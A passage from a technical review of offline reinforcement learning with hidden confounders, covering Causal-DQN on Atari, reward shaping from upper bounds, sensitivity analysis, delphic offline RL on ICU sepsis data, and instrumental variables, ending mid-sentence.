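DQN can fail on logged play even without confounding. Its target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, including actions that the log rarely contains in that situation. If the network overestimates one of them, an online learner soon tries that action and corrects the estimate. A learner with a fixed log can't try it, so the error spreads through later updates. Causal-DQN avoids this because every stored step lowers its estimates for the actions the demonstrator didn't take. Its gain may therefore come from ordinary pessimism about rare actions. A comparison with conservative Q-learning would have tested this, but all the baselines were versions of plain DQN.

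Much of Causal-DQN's advantage over DQN appears in the games where there is the least reason to expect confounding. In six of the twelve games, the masks hide only the score and the remaining lives. These may influence the demonstrator, but they have little effect on where the ball goes in Breakout, so they may not be confounders at all. Yet over those six games, DQN averaged 0.21 of the demonstrator's score and Causal-DQN 0.89. In Breakout, DQN scored less than a random player (1.2 against 1.7). The masks may still hide something relevant, since Li and colleagues note that the score or lives can indicate the level of difficulty. In every game, the demonstrator also had colour and a longer memory.

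A DQN that gathered its own data by playing the masked games, and so had no confounding, also did badly, averaging 0.13. It usually began to improve only after about three million steps, so a score near zero after one million steps is weak evidence that a log is confounded.

The games also don't match the theory, because their hidden variables persist. In Pong, the opponent's paddle responds to the ball by moving from its position in the previous frame, and the score carries over between frames. Causal-DQN may still work well in these games, but the proof doesn't explain why.

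The paper does not report two comparisons that would show how much of DQN's failure is due to confounding. The first is to train DQN on the same play with the whole screen visible. If DQN still failed, hidden information could not be the main cause. The second is to use a demonstrator trained on the masked screen, like B4MRL's agents that never saw the deleted variable. The paper does establish that Causal-DQN can learn good play from logs on which plain DQN fails.

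Li and colleagues extend their conclusion to human data, such as the internet videos used to train robots and the preferences used to train language models. They argue that more such data may amplify biases instead of improving performance. This may be true, but every demonstrator in their games was a trained network, and the researchers chose what information to hide.

*Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the approach to policies that can represent several good actions at once. In 25 tasks where the learner saw only images but the experts in the logs had acted on exact measurements of the scene, its success rate was 1.2 times that of methods that ignore confounding. In slides on the work, the researchers blame this mismatch for the sharp drop in offline RL's performance when images replace the measurements. But images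 also make it harder for any learner to locate objects, whatever the demonstrator saw, so the mismatch may not explain the whole drop.

### Doses and other continuous actions

The bound is uninformative when actions are continuous, such as doses. The probability that the demonstrator chose any exact dose is zero, so the logged data get zero weight. The lower bound for every dose is therefore the worst possible value.

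*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) adds a smoothness assumption to bound what would have happened under action $a$ in the cases where the demonstrator chose $a'$. If $a = a'$, the log records the outcome. Otherwise, the paper assumes that changing either action changes the distribution of next states by at most a constant $L$ times the size of the change. The unknown distribution for $a$ and $a'$ then differs from the logged distribution for an action between them by at most $L$ times the distance between $a$ and $a'$.

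If a success rate can change by at most 0.02 per unit of dose, patients who received 8 units would have had a success rate within 0.12 of their logged rate had they received 2 units instead. With a limit of 0.2 per unit, the margin would be 1.2, which is too wide to constrain a rate between 0 and 1. The limit, $L$, can't be determined from the log. The assumption also restricts how the demonstrator chose doses, since it requires that patients who received similar doses would have responded similarly to any given dose. A doctor who switches abruptly from one dose to another on seeing a grey face may violate it.

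### Upper bounds as a guide to exploration

A learner that can try actions has less reason to plan for the worst case, because it can find out whether an action is bad. It can use the upper end of each action's range to decide what to try. In the one-state example, the upper ends are 0.750 for $a_1$ and 0.556 for $a_0$, so an optimistic learner starts with $a_1$, the better treatment. If $a_1$ were worse, the learner would soon discover this from its own trials.

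Reward shaping is one way to pass on such advice. The learner receives extra reward for moving to states that look promising, according to a function $\phi$ called the potential:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the potential of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains, and the learner's actions don't affect it. The best policy is therefore unchanged even if $\phi$ is wrong, which makes shaping a relatively safe use for a log of doubtful quality. A bad potential can still slow learning considerably.

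Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, use an upper bound on the value of each state as the potential. Juliani and colleagues later extended it to tasks without a fixed length:

$$\overline{V}(s) = \max_a \Big[ P(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \overline{V}(s') \,\big|\, s,a\big] + \big(1 - P(a \mid s)\big)\big(r_{\max} + \gamma \max_{s''} \overline{V}(s'')\big)\Big]$$

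Replacing the worst case in the causal Bellman equation with the best case gives an upper bound. This bound favours rare actions, whereas the lower bound favours common ones. If there are several logs, each gives a valid upper bound, and the learner can use the smallest for each state.

In a small example from the 2025 paper, a robot walks down a hallway. When it is unsteady, it has to take a step of the right size, which changes at random. One demonstrator knows the right size and always takes it, while another always takes the wrong one. The learner can't see the right size, so the highest total reward it can expect from the start of the hallway is 5.0 if the robot is unsteady and 5.5 if it is steady. Ordinary value estimates from the first demonstrator's log are 10 in both conditions, so steadiness seems worthless. Estimates from the second demonstrator's log are −23 and −42, which makes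 steadiness look harmful. The upper bounds are 9.0 and 9.5. They are far too high, but shaping depends only on the difference between them, which is correct.

The researchers also proved a limit on the total reward the learner loses while exploring. The limit requires the potential to lie between the true best value and the number of steps in an episode, $H$. For some clearly inferior actions, the loss grows with $H^5$, compared with $H^6$ for the others. In simulated grids with hidden wind, one demonstrator crossed next to lava, moving only when the air was still. Shaping with ordinary values from the logs slowed the learner, which couldn't observe the wind and kept falling into the lava. Shaping with upper bounds led it to settle on a safe route. In an empty grid without lava, all the shaping methods performed about equally well.

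### Upper bounds for simulated robots

Juliani and colleagues adapted the method to robots with continuous actions. They replaced the probability of an action with a fitted probability density, and they used a good state near the current one in place of the best state anywhere. They also averaged over the demonstrator's actions instead of taking the best one. The result may therefore no longer be an upper bound, though using it to shape rewards should still leave the best policy unchanged.

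Their settings may weaken even that protection. They list a discount factor of 1 for the shaping terms and 0.99 for the task, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. Each state the learner visits carries an extra bonus of about 1% of its scaled potential.

They hid one or more readings from several simulated robots and compared learners on 18 variants. All the learners practised online with SAC. The table gives the best average score for some of the variants. "Conservative shaping" uses values from conservative Q-learning as the potential, and "memory" is a SAC learner that has a recurrent network and does not use the log.

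| Robot and hidden reading | SAC alone | Conservative shaping | Upper-bound shaping | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper, four readings of rotation | 372 | 422 | 1,442 | 3,468 |
| Hopper, all four angles | 304 | 557 | 305 | 460 |
| HalfCheetah, angle of the front tip | 2,013 | 2,039 | 2,055 | 7,957 |
| Ant, forward velocity | 3,084 | 2,792 | 3,389 | 994 |
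| Ant, one reading of rotation | 3,750 | 3,190 | 2,963 | 1,225 |
| Adroit hand, opening a door | 1,472 | 415 | 1,725 | −27 |
| Adroit hand, moving a ball | 24 | 13 | 30 | 23 |

Over the 18 variants, upper-bound shaping averaged 1.29 times the score of SAC alone, compared with 0.85 for conservative shaping. Much of the gain comes from one Hopper variant with four rotation readings hidden, and the average without it is 1.14. Memory had a higher average, 1.93, because it did extremely well on a few Hopper and HalfCheetah variants. But it failed on several of the more complex robots, and its median was 0.89, compared with 1.09 for upper-bound shaping.

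The success of policies that use memory shows that these hidden readings persist and leave traces in the robot's recent history. The tests therefore don't match the model used to derive the bound, as was also the case with the Atari games.

In Hopper, Juliani and colleagues found that shaping generally helped more when the hidden reading was more strongly connected to later reward, up to a point. When all four angles were missing, shaping made no difference. They take the general pattern as support for their account of confounding. However, a reading strongly connected to reward is also more useful to the learner, so hiding it leaves more room for any kind of help to improve performance.

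The comparison with conservative shaping has a similar weakness. Conservative values are deliberately low and upper bounds are deliberately high, and optimism encourages exploration even when a log is unconfounded. Testing an optimistic potential that ignores confounding would separate the effect of optimism from the effect of accounting for confounding. Repeating the experiment with logs from demonstrators that never saw the hidden reading would also separate them.

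Of the logs used here, only the Adroit logs include human data. They contain about two million steps per task. The paper's description suggests that a trained agent and an imitation policy supplied about a million each, which would leave fewer than 10,000 from human demonstrators. On the door task, upper-bound shaping had a slightly higher best score than SAC alone, but the standard deviation between runs was about 1,400 for both. The difference was clearer at the end of training, when upper-bound shaping averaged 1,289 and SAC alone had fallen to 71. On the ball task, every method scored very low.

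## Limiting how strongly the hidden variable can act

Without any limit on the hidden variable, the ranges for two actions always overlap or touch, so we can never tell from the log which action is better. But suppose doctors report that a patient's appearance changes their choice of treatment only slightly. Sensitivity analysis expresses this belief as a number, usually written $\Gamma$ (gamma), which limits how far the hidden variable can shift the demonstrator's choice. The analyst then computes the lowest and highest value each action could have within that limit. At $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden variable has no influence on the choice, and the logged rates are correct.

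### Three definitions of Γ

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, limit the odds of an action, meaning the probability that the demonstrator takes it divided by the probability that it doesn't. They compare the odds for one value of the hidden variable with the average odds in the log:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)}{1-\pi_b(a \mid s,u)} \bigg/ \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)}{1-\pi_b(a \mid s)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

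Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, compare two values of the hidden variable, $u$ and $u'$, with each other. For any two actions $a$ and $a'$,

$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)}{\pi_b(a' \mid s,u)} \bigg/ \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u')}{\pi_b(a' \mid s,u')} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

where $s$ now stands for the whole recorded history. Pace and colleagues use a ratio of probabilities instead of odds, and they use it to describe how confounded a dataset is, not as an assumption:

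$$\Gamma = \max_{s,a,z,z'} \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,z)}{\pi_b(a \mid s,z')}$$

The three definitions can give very different values of $\Gamma$ for the same demonstrator. In the log of 1,800 episodes, the demonstrator gives the aggressive treatment to 90% of ill-looking patients, 10% of well-looking ones and 37% overall. $\Gamma$ is then 15.5 under Kallus and Zhou's definition, 81 under that of Namkoong and colleagues, and 9 under that of Pace and colleagues.

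### One decision

A limit on $\Gamma$ restricts how much the patients who received action $a$ can differ from those who received something else. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(u \mid s, \text{another action})}{P(u \mid s, a)} = \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)}{1-\pi_b(a \mid s)} \cdot \frac{1-\pi_b(a \mid s,u)}{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)}$$

The right side is the reciprocal of the ratio that Kallus and Zhou limit, so it also lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$. No kind of patient can be more than $\Gamma$ times as common in one group as in the other. If the other patients had received $a$, their success and failure rates would therefore each have been within a factor of $\Gamma$ of the corresponding logged rate.

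Take $\Gamma = 2$ and the aggressive treatment, which succeeded for 29.5% of the patients who received it. Among the other 63% of patients, it would have succeeded for between 14.8% and 59.1%. Averaging over both groups gives a range of 0.202 to 0.483. Ignoring sampling error, the ranges for other limits are:

| Limit on $\Gamma$ | $a_0$ (mild) | $a_1$ (aggressive) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
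| 1.5 | 0.285 to 0.384 | 0.233 to 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.265 to 0.444 | 0.202 to 0.483 |
| 5 | 0.229 to 0.523 | 0.146 to 0.652 |
| 15.5 | 0.213 to 0.556 | 0.120 to 0.713 |
| None | 0.206 to 0.572 | 0.108 to 0.742 |
| True value | 0.278 | 0.417 |

The mild treatment is certain to be better only while $\Gamma$ is below about 1.10. To trust the logged ranking, an analyst would have to believe that a patient's appearance never moves the doctor's probability of choosing the aggressive treatment outside 34.5% to 38.9%, which is hard to believe when the doctor sees the patients.

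Both ranges contain the true values once $\Gamma$ reaches 1.65, although the demonstrator's actual $\Gamma$ is 15.5. $\Gamma$ limits only the hidden variable's effect on the choice, so the ranges allow for a hidden variable that predicts recovery perfectly. They contain the true values at a much lower $\Gamma$ because appearance, the hidden variable in this example, predicts recovery rather weakly. A limit that is too low can therefore still give a correct range, but an analyst can't rely on this.

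A learner that chooses by the lower end picks the mild treatment at every value of $\Gamma$. Sensitivity analysis shows that the log doesn't support this choice, but not that the aggressive treatment is better. In the example of two worlds that share a log, a limit below 9 rules out World 2, but other worlds in which $a_1$ is better fit the log until the limit falls to 1.25.

### Repeated confounding

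Weak confounding of each decision can add up to a very large bias. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a hidden variable that equals 1 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest. The return equals this variable, whatever the demonstrator does. At each step the demonstrator picks action 1 with probability $\sqrt{\Gamma}/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$ if the variable is 1, and with probability $1/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$ if it is 0. With $\Gamma = 2$, these probabilities are 59% and 41%.

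Among logged episodes in which the demonstrator picked action 1 at all $T$ steps, the odds of a return of 1 are $\Gamma^{T/2}$ to 1. Ordinary importance sampling therefore estimates the value of "always action 1" at 0.59 for one decision, 0.85 for five and 0.97 for ten. The true value is 0.5 in each case.

Bounds widen just as quickly, because importance sampling multiplies one weight per decision and each weight may be wrong by a factor of up to $\Gamma$. Over 20 decisions with $\Gamma = 2$, the weight of a single episode may be wrong by a factor of about a million. A bound that allows for this rules out almost no possible return. Kallus and Zhou warn that an analyst who allows arbitrary persistent confounders may have to be "exponentially conservative". Both papers avoid this by restricting when or how the hidden variable acts.

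### One confounded decision in a sequence

Namkoong and colleagues assume that the hidden variable directly affects only one decision, at a known time. Their example is the choice of whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives at hospital. An undiagnosed heart condition may delay the sepsis diagnosis and the antibiotics, and also make death more likely. They assume that after the antibiotics decision, staff follow protocols based on recorded measurements.

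The method has to bound the returns of patients who received a different action at the confounded step. With returns of 0 or 1, their odds of success may differ from the logged odds by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. For other returns, the method fits a regression with a lopsided loss:

$$\ell_\Gamma(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Gamma\, x_-^2 + x_+^2\big)$$

Here $x$ is the return minus the prediction, $x_+$ is the amount by which the return exceeds the prediction, and $x_-$ is the amount by which it falls short. Shortfalls count $\Gamma$ times as much as excesses, which pulls the prediction below the ordinary average and gives a lower bound. Ordinary importance weights account for the unconfounded decisions.

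In a sepsis simulator with five decisions, the researchers confounded the first one with $\Gamma = 5$ and compared a policy that gives antibiotics on arrival with one that doesn't. The lower bound for the antibiotics policy stayed above the upper bound for the other policy until the assumed $\Gamma$ reached 5.6, so the method confirmed the correct ranking. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides returns by $\Gamma$, confirmed it only up to $\Gamma = 1.75$.

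The second simulation involved two decisions about speech therapy for autistic children. At $\Gamma = 2$, standard estimates favoured the worse of two treatment plans, but the new lower bound showed that confounding alone could explain that plan's apparent advantage.

A conclusion that fails this test would also fail if more decisions were confounded, but one that passes could still fail then. Extending the method to even a few confounded decisions leads to an optimisation problem that Namkoong and colleagues did not solve. They also found that beyond about ten steps, too few logged episodes resembled the policy under evaluation for the estimates to be reliable.

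### A fresh hidden variable at every step

Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every step of an infinite sequence, but they assume that the hidden variable is memoryless, as it is when the environment draws it independently at each step. They also assume that rewards depend only on recorded variables.

Their method avoids multiplying weights along an episode. It works with $w(s)$, the long-run frequency with which the new policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, divided by the demonstrator's frequency. The visits to a state must equal the flow into it, which gives

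$$w(s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)}\, w(s) \,\bigg|\, s'\right]$$

The average is over logged steps that ended in $s'$. The denominator is unknown, but $\Gamma$ limits its possible values. The method searches over every $w$ that satisfies the equation for some permitted denominator, and reports the lowest and highest average reward that these $w$ give.

The earlier engine example shows why such a range can stay useful even over an infinite horizon. The operator keeps the engine 25% or 75% of the time, depending on the hidden grade, and 50% overall, so $\Gamma$ is 3. Under a policy that always keeps the engine, the probability that a low-mileage engine degrades is then between 0.40 and 0.73. If the analyst knows the rewards and what a replacement does, the value at low mileage is between 4.04 and 6.03, compared with 3.72 to 6.81 without a limit. The true value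 is 5.34. The range stays this narrow because the only unknown is the degradation probability, which is the same in every period.

A patient's diagnosis violates the assumption, because it persists and past treatment partly determines which patients are still on the ward. Exact bounds are also hard to compute, and Kallus and Zhou could find them only for small problems, such as a walk between two states and a grid of nine squares with hidden wind. They offer an approximate method for larger problems. They use their bounds to evaluate a given policy and leave learning a robust policy to later work.

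### Choosing a value

We can't estimate $\Gamma$ from the log, because worlds with different values of $\Gamma$ can generate the same log. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. One could ask a doctor, "You treat 37 of every 100 patients with this chart aggressively. How many would you treat if they all looked grey and drowsy?" An answer of 60 corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of about 2.6 by Kallus and Zhou's definition. The doctor's answer may be wrong, since people don't always know what influences them.

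An analyst can also find the $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion fails, known as its design sensitivity. This value is 5.6 for the simulated antibiotics and 1.10 for the sepsis ward. The experts then only have to judge whether a hidden variable that strong is plausible.

$\Gamma$ has to hold for every patient, so a few extreme cases can make it very large. If doctors never give a drug to patients who mention an allergy, and nobody records the allergy, no finite $\Gamma$ is correct. A doctor's average behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how large $\Gamma$ should be.

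### Delphic offline RL

Pace and colleagues replace the explicit limit with a set of fitted models, each describing a possible world with its own hidden variable. They call the variation in a policy's estimated value across these models delphic uncertainty, after the ambiguous oracle at Delphi.

Let $w$ be a world and $\theta$ the parameters of the value estimate within it. The variance of the estimated value then splits into three parts:

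$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid \theta, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \theta, w])\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta \mathbb{E}[Q \mid \theta, w]\big)}_{\text{delphic}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and vanishes as the log grows. Delphic uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data and no chance events. This split follows from the law of total variance and holds for any probability distribution over worlds, but the log doesn't determine that distribution.

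The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a model that infers a hidden variable $z$ from each logged episode, then uses it to predict the demonstrator's actions and returns.
2. Fit more models with different network designs, different prior distributions for $z$, and between 1 and 16 hidden dimensions.
3. Use each model to estimate the value of the learner's current policy, by reweighting the predicted returns and averaging over $z$.
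4. Subtract the variance of these estimates, $u_d(s,a)$, from the usual learning target:

$$Q'_{\text{target}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) - \lambda\, u_d(s,a)$$

The usual target here comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), so the learner also estimates the value of rare actions conservatively. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new penalty.

The penalty steers the learner away from actions with uncertain values but doesn't correct those values. In the example of two worlds with the same log, $a_0$ is worth 0.6 in the first world and 0.4 in the second, while $a_1$ is worth 0.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second. Both actions have a variance of 0.01, so their penalties are equal and the learner still picks $a_0$ because its logged rate is higher.

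The method works better when confounding affects some actions more than others. Pace and colleagues tested it on a one-step problem with three actions whose logged rewards were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, but whose true values were 0.41, 0.5 and 0.41. The fitted worlds differed strongly on the first and third actions (0.29 and 0.28) and hardly at all on the second (0.02), so the penalty led the learner to choose the second action, which was the best.

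### The sepsis simulation

The larger test used a simulator of intensive care patients. The hidden variable was diabetes, which one patient in five had. The demonstrator knew which patients had it and acted nearly optimally, except for choosing at random 10% of the time. The learner saw four vital signs and could give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation.

As intended, Delphic uncertainty rose with the strength of confounding and didn't shrink as the log grew. It was also highest for vasopressors given alone, and vasopressors were the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

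The scores below are over ten runs at $\Gamma = 46$, using Pace and colleagues' definition of $\Gamma$. BCQ considers only actions similar to those in the log.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Delphic offline RL | 54.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 38.5 |
| CQL | 31.1 |
| CQL with memory in values and policy | 23.5 |
| BCQ | 18.5 |
| Learning by trial in the simulator | 67.8 |

The 95% margins ranged from about 1 to 5 points, so the delphic method's advantage is clear in this simulator. Adding memory made CQL perform worse, as expected if the learner's actions produce histories unlike the demonstrator's.

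### Do a few models represent every compatible world?

The trained models probably don't cover every compatible world. Pace and colleagues define a compatible world as one that gives every possible episode the same probability as the real process, but they train each model to predict actions and returns, which is a weaker requirement. They used 10 models for the simulation and 15 for hospital records because they found that average uncertainty levels off at about those numbers. More models of the same type would therefore add little, but networks trained in the same way could still all miss an unusual world in which the policy does badly.

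The fitted models can also overstate the confounding. The researchers tried discarding every model in which the demonstrator depended on the hidden variable more strongly than $\Gamma = 46$, the true value for that log. Only 2 of the 10 remained, so most of the models behind the good result were more confounded than the real system. The score fell from 54.9 with all ten models to 32.7 with the remaining two, though this may be because two models are too few to measure disagreement.

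Choosing by the worst of the ten worlds also did badly, scoring 18.1, so the variance penalty's success doesn't come from accurately approximating the set of compatible worlds. The penalty seems to work as a rule of thumb for identifying heavily confounded actions. A bound is guaranteed to hold whenever its $\Gamma$ is large enough, but the penalty has no such guarantee. Pace and colleagues describe how best to approximate the set of worlds as an open question.

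### Intensive-care records with variables withheld

Pace and colleagues then used HiRID, a public dataset of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays in Bern, with over 200 measured variables. Each hour, the learner chose whether to give fluids and whether to give vasopressors. It received a reward of 1 for an hour without circulatory failure, 2 for the hour of recovery, and $-1$ for an hour of failure. To create known confounders, the team withheld up to 14 recorded variables, including age, weight, diagnoses and surgical status.

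The table gives estimated scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with 95% margins of about 1 point.

| Withheld | $\Gamma$ | BCQ | Cloning | CQL | Delphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 62.6 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Orthopaedic diagnosis | 3.4 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 58.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

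The delphic method and CQL scored about the same when no variables were withheld. When all 14 were withheld, the delphic method scored 2.9 points higher than CQL and 2.6 points higher than cloning. Withholding them lowered CQL's score by 8.9 points and cloning's by 5.8. Since cloning lost that much without ever estimating values, much of CQL's loss may come from missing information rather than confounding bias.

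The $\Gamma$ column is also a rough benchmark for sensitivity analysis. If a recorded variable such as age can have a $\Gamma$ of 48, a limit of 2 for everything doctors see but don't record looks optimistic. But the values in the column are probably too high. The researchers compared patients within five bands of a severity score, without holding the other 200 variables fixed. They also took the largest ratio over many groups, and chance inflates that maximum when groups are small.

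### What the scores leave uncorrected

Nobody treated patients with these policies. The scores come from the same records, by a method that gives the evaluator the withheld variables $z$:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s,z)}\big(r - \hat Q(s,a,z)\big) + \hat Q(s,\pi(s),z)\right]$$

The last term is a model's estimate of the policy's value, and the first corrects it using logged steps. Because both terms use $z$, the evaluation can adjust for the variables that the researchers withheld, but not for influences that no column records, such as a patient's grey face or a family's wishes. The $\Gamma$ of 1 in the table's first row means only that the researchers withheld nothing. They acknowledge that the records omit other influences on treatment, and they leave these out of the analysis.

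*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes this as the core problem of acute-care studies: the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures. The leftover bias can make less treatment look good. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) notes that in earlier sepsis research, a policy of giving no drugs had a high estimated value compared with clinicians' practice, under the same evaluation methods that researchers had used to justify learned policies.

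This matters for the delphic policy, which differed most from the doctors in severely ill patients, giving them less fluid and fewer vasopressors. Pace and colleagues consider this reasonable when a treatment might have unknown adverse effects. However, withholding support from a patient with failing circulation isn't obviously cautious, and the evaluation might favour the policy for the wrong reason.

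In a separate check, six clinicians saw 45 synthetic patient histories on which the policies disagreed, and chose between two treatments without knowing which policy had recommended each. With all 14 variables withheld, they preferred the delphic policy to cloning about 58% of the time, and CQL to cloning about 41% of the time. With nothing withheld, they preferred cloning to both.

These preferences agree with the estimated scores in the confounded case, but they are weak evidence, partly because they do not measure the results of treatment. The 45 histories covered five levels of withheld information, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 66% of the time. The clinicians also could not see the variables hidden from the policies. One remarked that missing information would make their own treatment more conservative, so the clinicians may have favoured the delphic policy because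 it was conservative.

### When stopping treatment means comfort care

Doctors may stop vasopressors because a patient is recovering, or because the patient and family have decided against further life support. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that records often don't label which reason applied. The share of intensive care deaths that follow the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment varies from 0% to 84%. Guidelines call for more vasopressor support when blood pressure stays low, but when patients move to comfort care, the data show support falling while blood pressure is low. A model may then learn to withdraw treatment as a response to severe illness.

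The goal of care is a hidden confounder because it affects both treatment and survival. Its effect depends on how the learner uses the logged data. Suppose 100 patients have the same alarming measurements. Thirty have moved to comfort care, so doctors stop their vasopressors and all 30 die. The other 70 continue treatment, and 35 survive. A policy trained to imitate the doctors stops treatment for a random 30% of such patients, including some who want every chance of survival.

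In the data, no patients survive after stopping vasopressors and 50% survive after continuing, so a learner that estimates values will continue them. If the comfort-care patients would have died anyway, only 35% would survive if everyone continued, and the learner overestimates the benefit of vasopressors. The risk of copying withdrawal therefore applies mainly to imitation learning and to offline RL methods that stay close to it.

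*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* proposes a system that reconstructs policies from physiological states alone. But two patients with the same physiology can have different goals of care, so recording the goal would be a more direct remedy.

Researchers sometimes try to remove these patients from the data. Ji and colleagues, who rebuilt the AI Clinician from 20,090 intensive-care admissions, excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. This rule selects patients partly by outcome. It also removes anyone who died because doctors stopped treatment too early but keeps those who survived the same decision, so stopping may look safer than it was.

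The rule can miss patients too. One man in the study had advanced lung cancer, and his doctors moved him to comfort care 12 days after his recorded trajectory ended. The model, whose only objective was survival, predicted in every simulated course that he would be alive after 90 days.

Liao and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues' study when they warn that policies may reproduce the withdrawal of treatment for comfort care, but the policy in that study tended to overtreat. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 patient states in which clinicians most rarely chose the recommended treatment. The policy recommended vasopressors in 87 of these states, whereas the clinicians' most common treatment included none in 99 of them. Small samples may explain much of this difference. In one state, all six patients who received the recommended treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the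 usual one.

Ji and colleagues found these problems by having clinicians read selected patients' notes alongside the courses the model predicted. The notes contained facts the model lacked, such as one patient's cancer and another's normal recovery from heart surgery. Adding such facts to the recorded state removes a confounder, so researchers don't have to guess its strength, but this works only for facts that somebody wrote down.

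## Instruments, proxies and data from several places

When nobody recorded how a patient looked, other data can sometimes make up for the missing information. A random event may have pushed doctors towards a treatment, or other notes may reflect the patient's appearance. The learner may also be able to run its own trials or use records from other hospitals. Each kind of data makes a treatment's effect identifiable, but only under an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm.

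### A nudge from outside

An instrument is a recorded variable that changes which action the demonstrator takes but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a hospital's computer reminds doctors about a treatment for a random half of the patients with the same chart. Without the reminder, doctors treat 30% of patients, and 50% of all patients recover. With it, they treat 70%, and 58% of all patients recover.

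Because the reminder is random, both halves contain the same mix of ill-looking and well-looking patients. The extra 40% of patients who receive treatment must therefore account for the whole rise in recovery. With $i=1$ for a reminder and $i=0$ for none, the effect is

$$\frac{P(r{=}1 \mid i{=}1) - P(r{=}1 \mid i{=}0)}{P(a{=}1 \mid i{=}1) - P(a{=}1 \mid i{=}0)} = \frac{0.58 - 0.50}{0.70 - 0.30} = 0.20$$

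This is the average effect for the 40% of patients whose treatment depends on the reminder, provided that no doctor withholds treatment because of it. It does not measure the effect on the 30% whom doctors treat anyway or the 30% whom they never treat. If treatment lowered the recovery rate in those two groups by 0.20, treating everyone instead of nobody would lower the overall rate by 0.04. A learner that must choose one treatment for every patient with this chart needs the overall effect.

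The estimate also fails if the reminder helps patients in some other way, such as by prompting nurses to check on them more often. If the extra checks raised recovery by 0.04, the treatment's real effect would be only 0.10. A weak reminder makes this error larger. If the reminder changed the treatment of only 10% of patients, the same 0.04 would inflate the estimate by 0.40. Chance errors grow too. With 1,000 patients in each half, the standard error is about 0.06 for the strong reminder and about 0.22 for the weak one.

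Hospitals rarely nudge doctors towards a treatment at random, so analysts look for instruments that arise by accident. A doctor's habit of favouring one of two drugs could serve as one if the log identifies the doctor. It would fail if the sickest patients went to particular doctors, or if doctors with that habit also gave better care in other ways. In Shao's airline pricing example, holidays raise both fares and sales, so higher fares can appear to sell more tickets. The price of fuel could serve as an instrument here because it changes fares but should not change how many people want to fly. It could still fail, since expensive oil also makes driving more expensive and may lead some people to fly instead.

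### Instruments over several decisions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses an instrument at every step of a sequence. It also assumes that the nudge changes the probability of treatment by the same amount whatever the value of the hidden variable, so that the effect for the 40% can be taken as an effect for everyone.

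To see how this works, suppose a third of the patients look ill. The reminder raises the share treated from 50% to 90% among them, and from 20% to 60% among the rest. These numbers are consistent with the totals above, and they could produce the following records:

| | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with a reminder | 700 | 424 | 300 | 156 |
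| 1,000 patients without one | 300 | 168 | 700 | 332 |

In the combined log, 59.2% of treated patients and 48.8% of untreated ones recovered, a difference of only 0.10. But the reminder added 400 treated patients, a third of whom look ill, as in the whole population. They account for $424-168=256$ more recoveries among the treated, so $256/400=64\%$ of patients would recover if everyone were treated. By the same reasoning, $(332-156)/400=44\%$ would recover if nobody were treated.

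The assumption would fail if doctors already treated 90% of ill-looking patients without a reminder. A reminder could then raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points, while it might raise the rate for other patients by far more.

For a sequence, Fu and colleagues build the same subtraction into the Bellman equation. With two actions, it becomes

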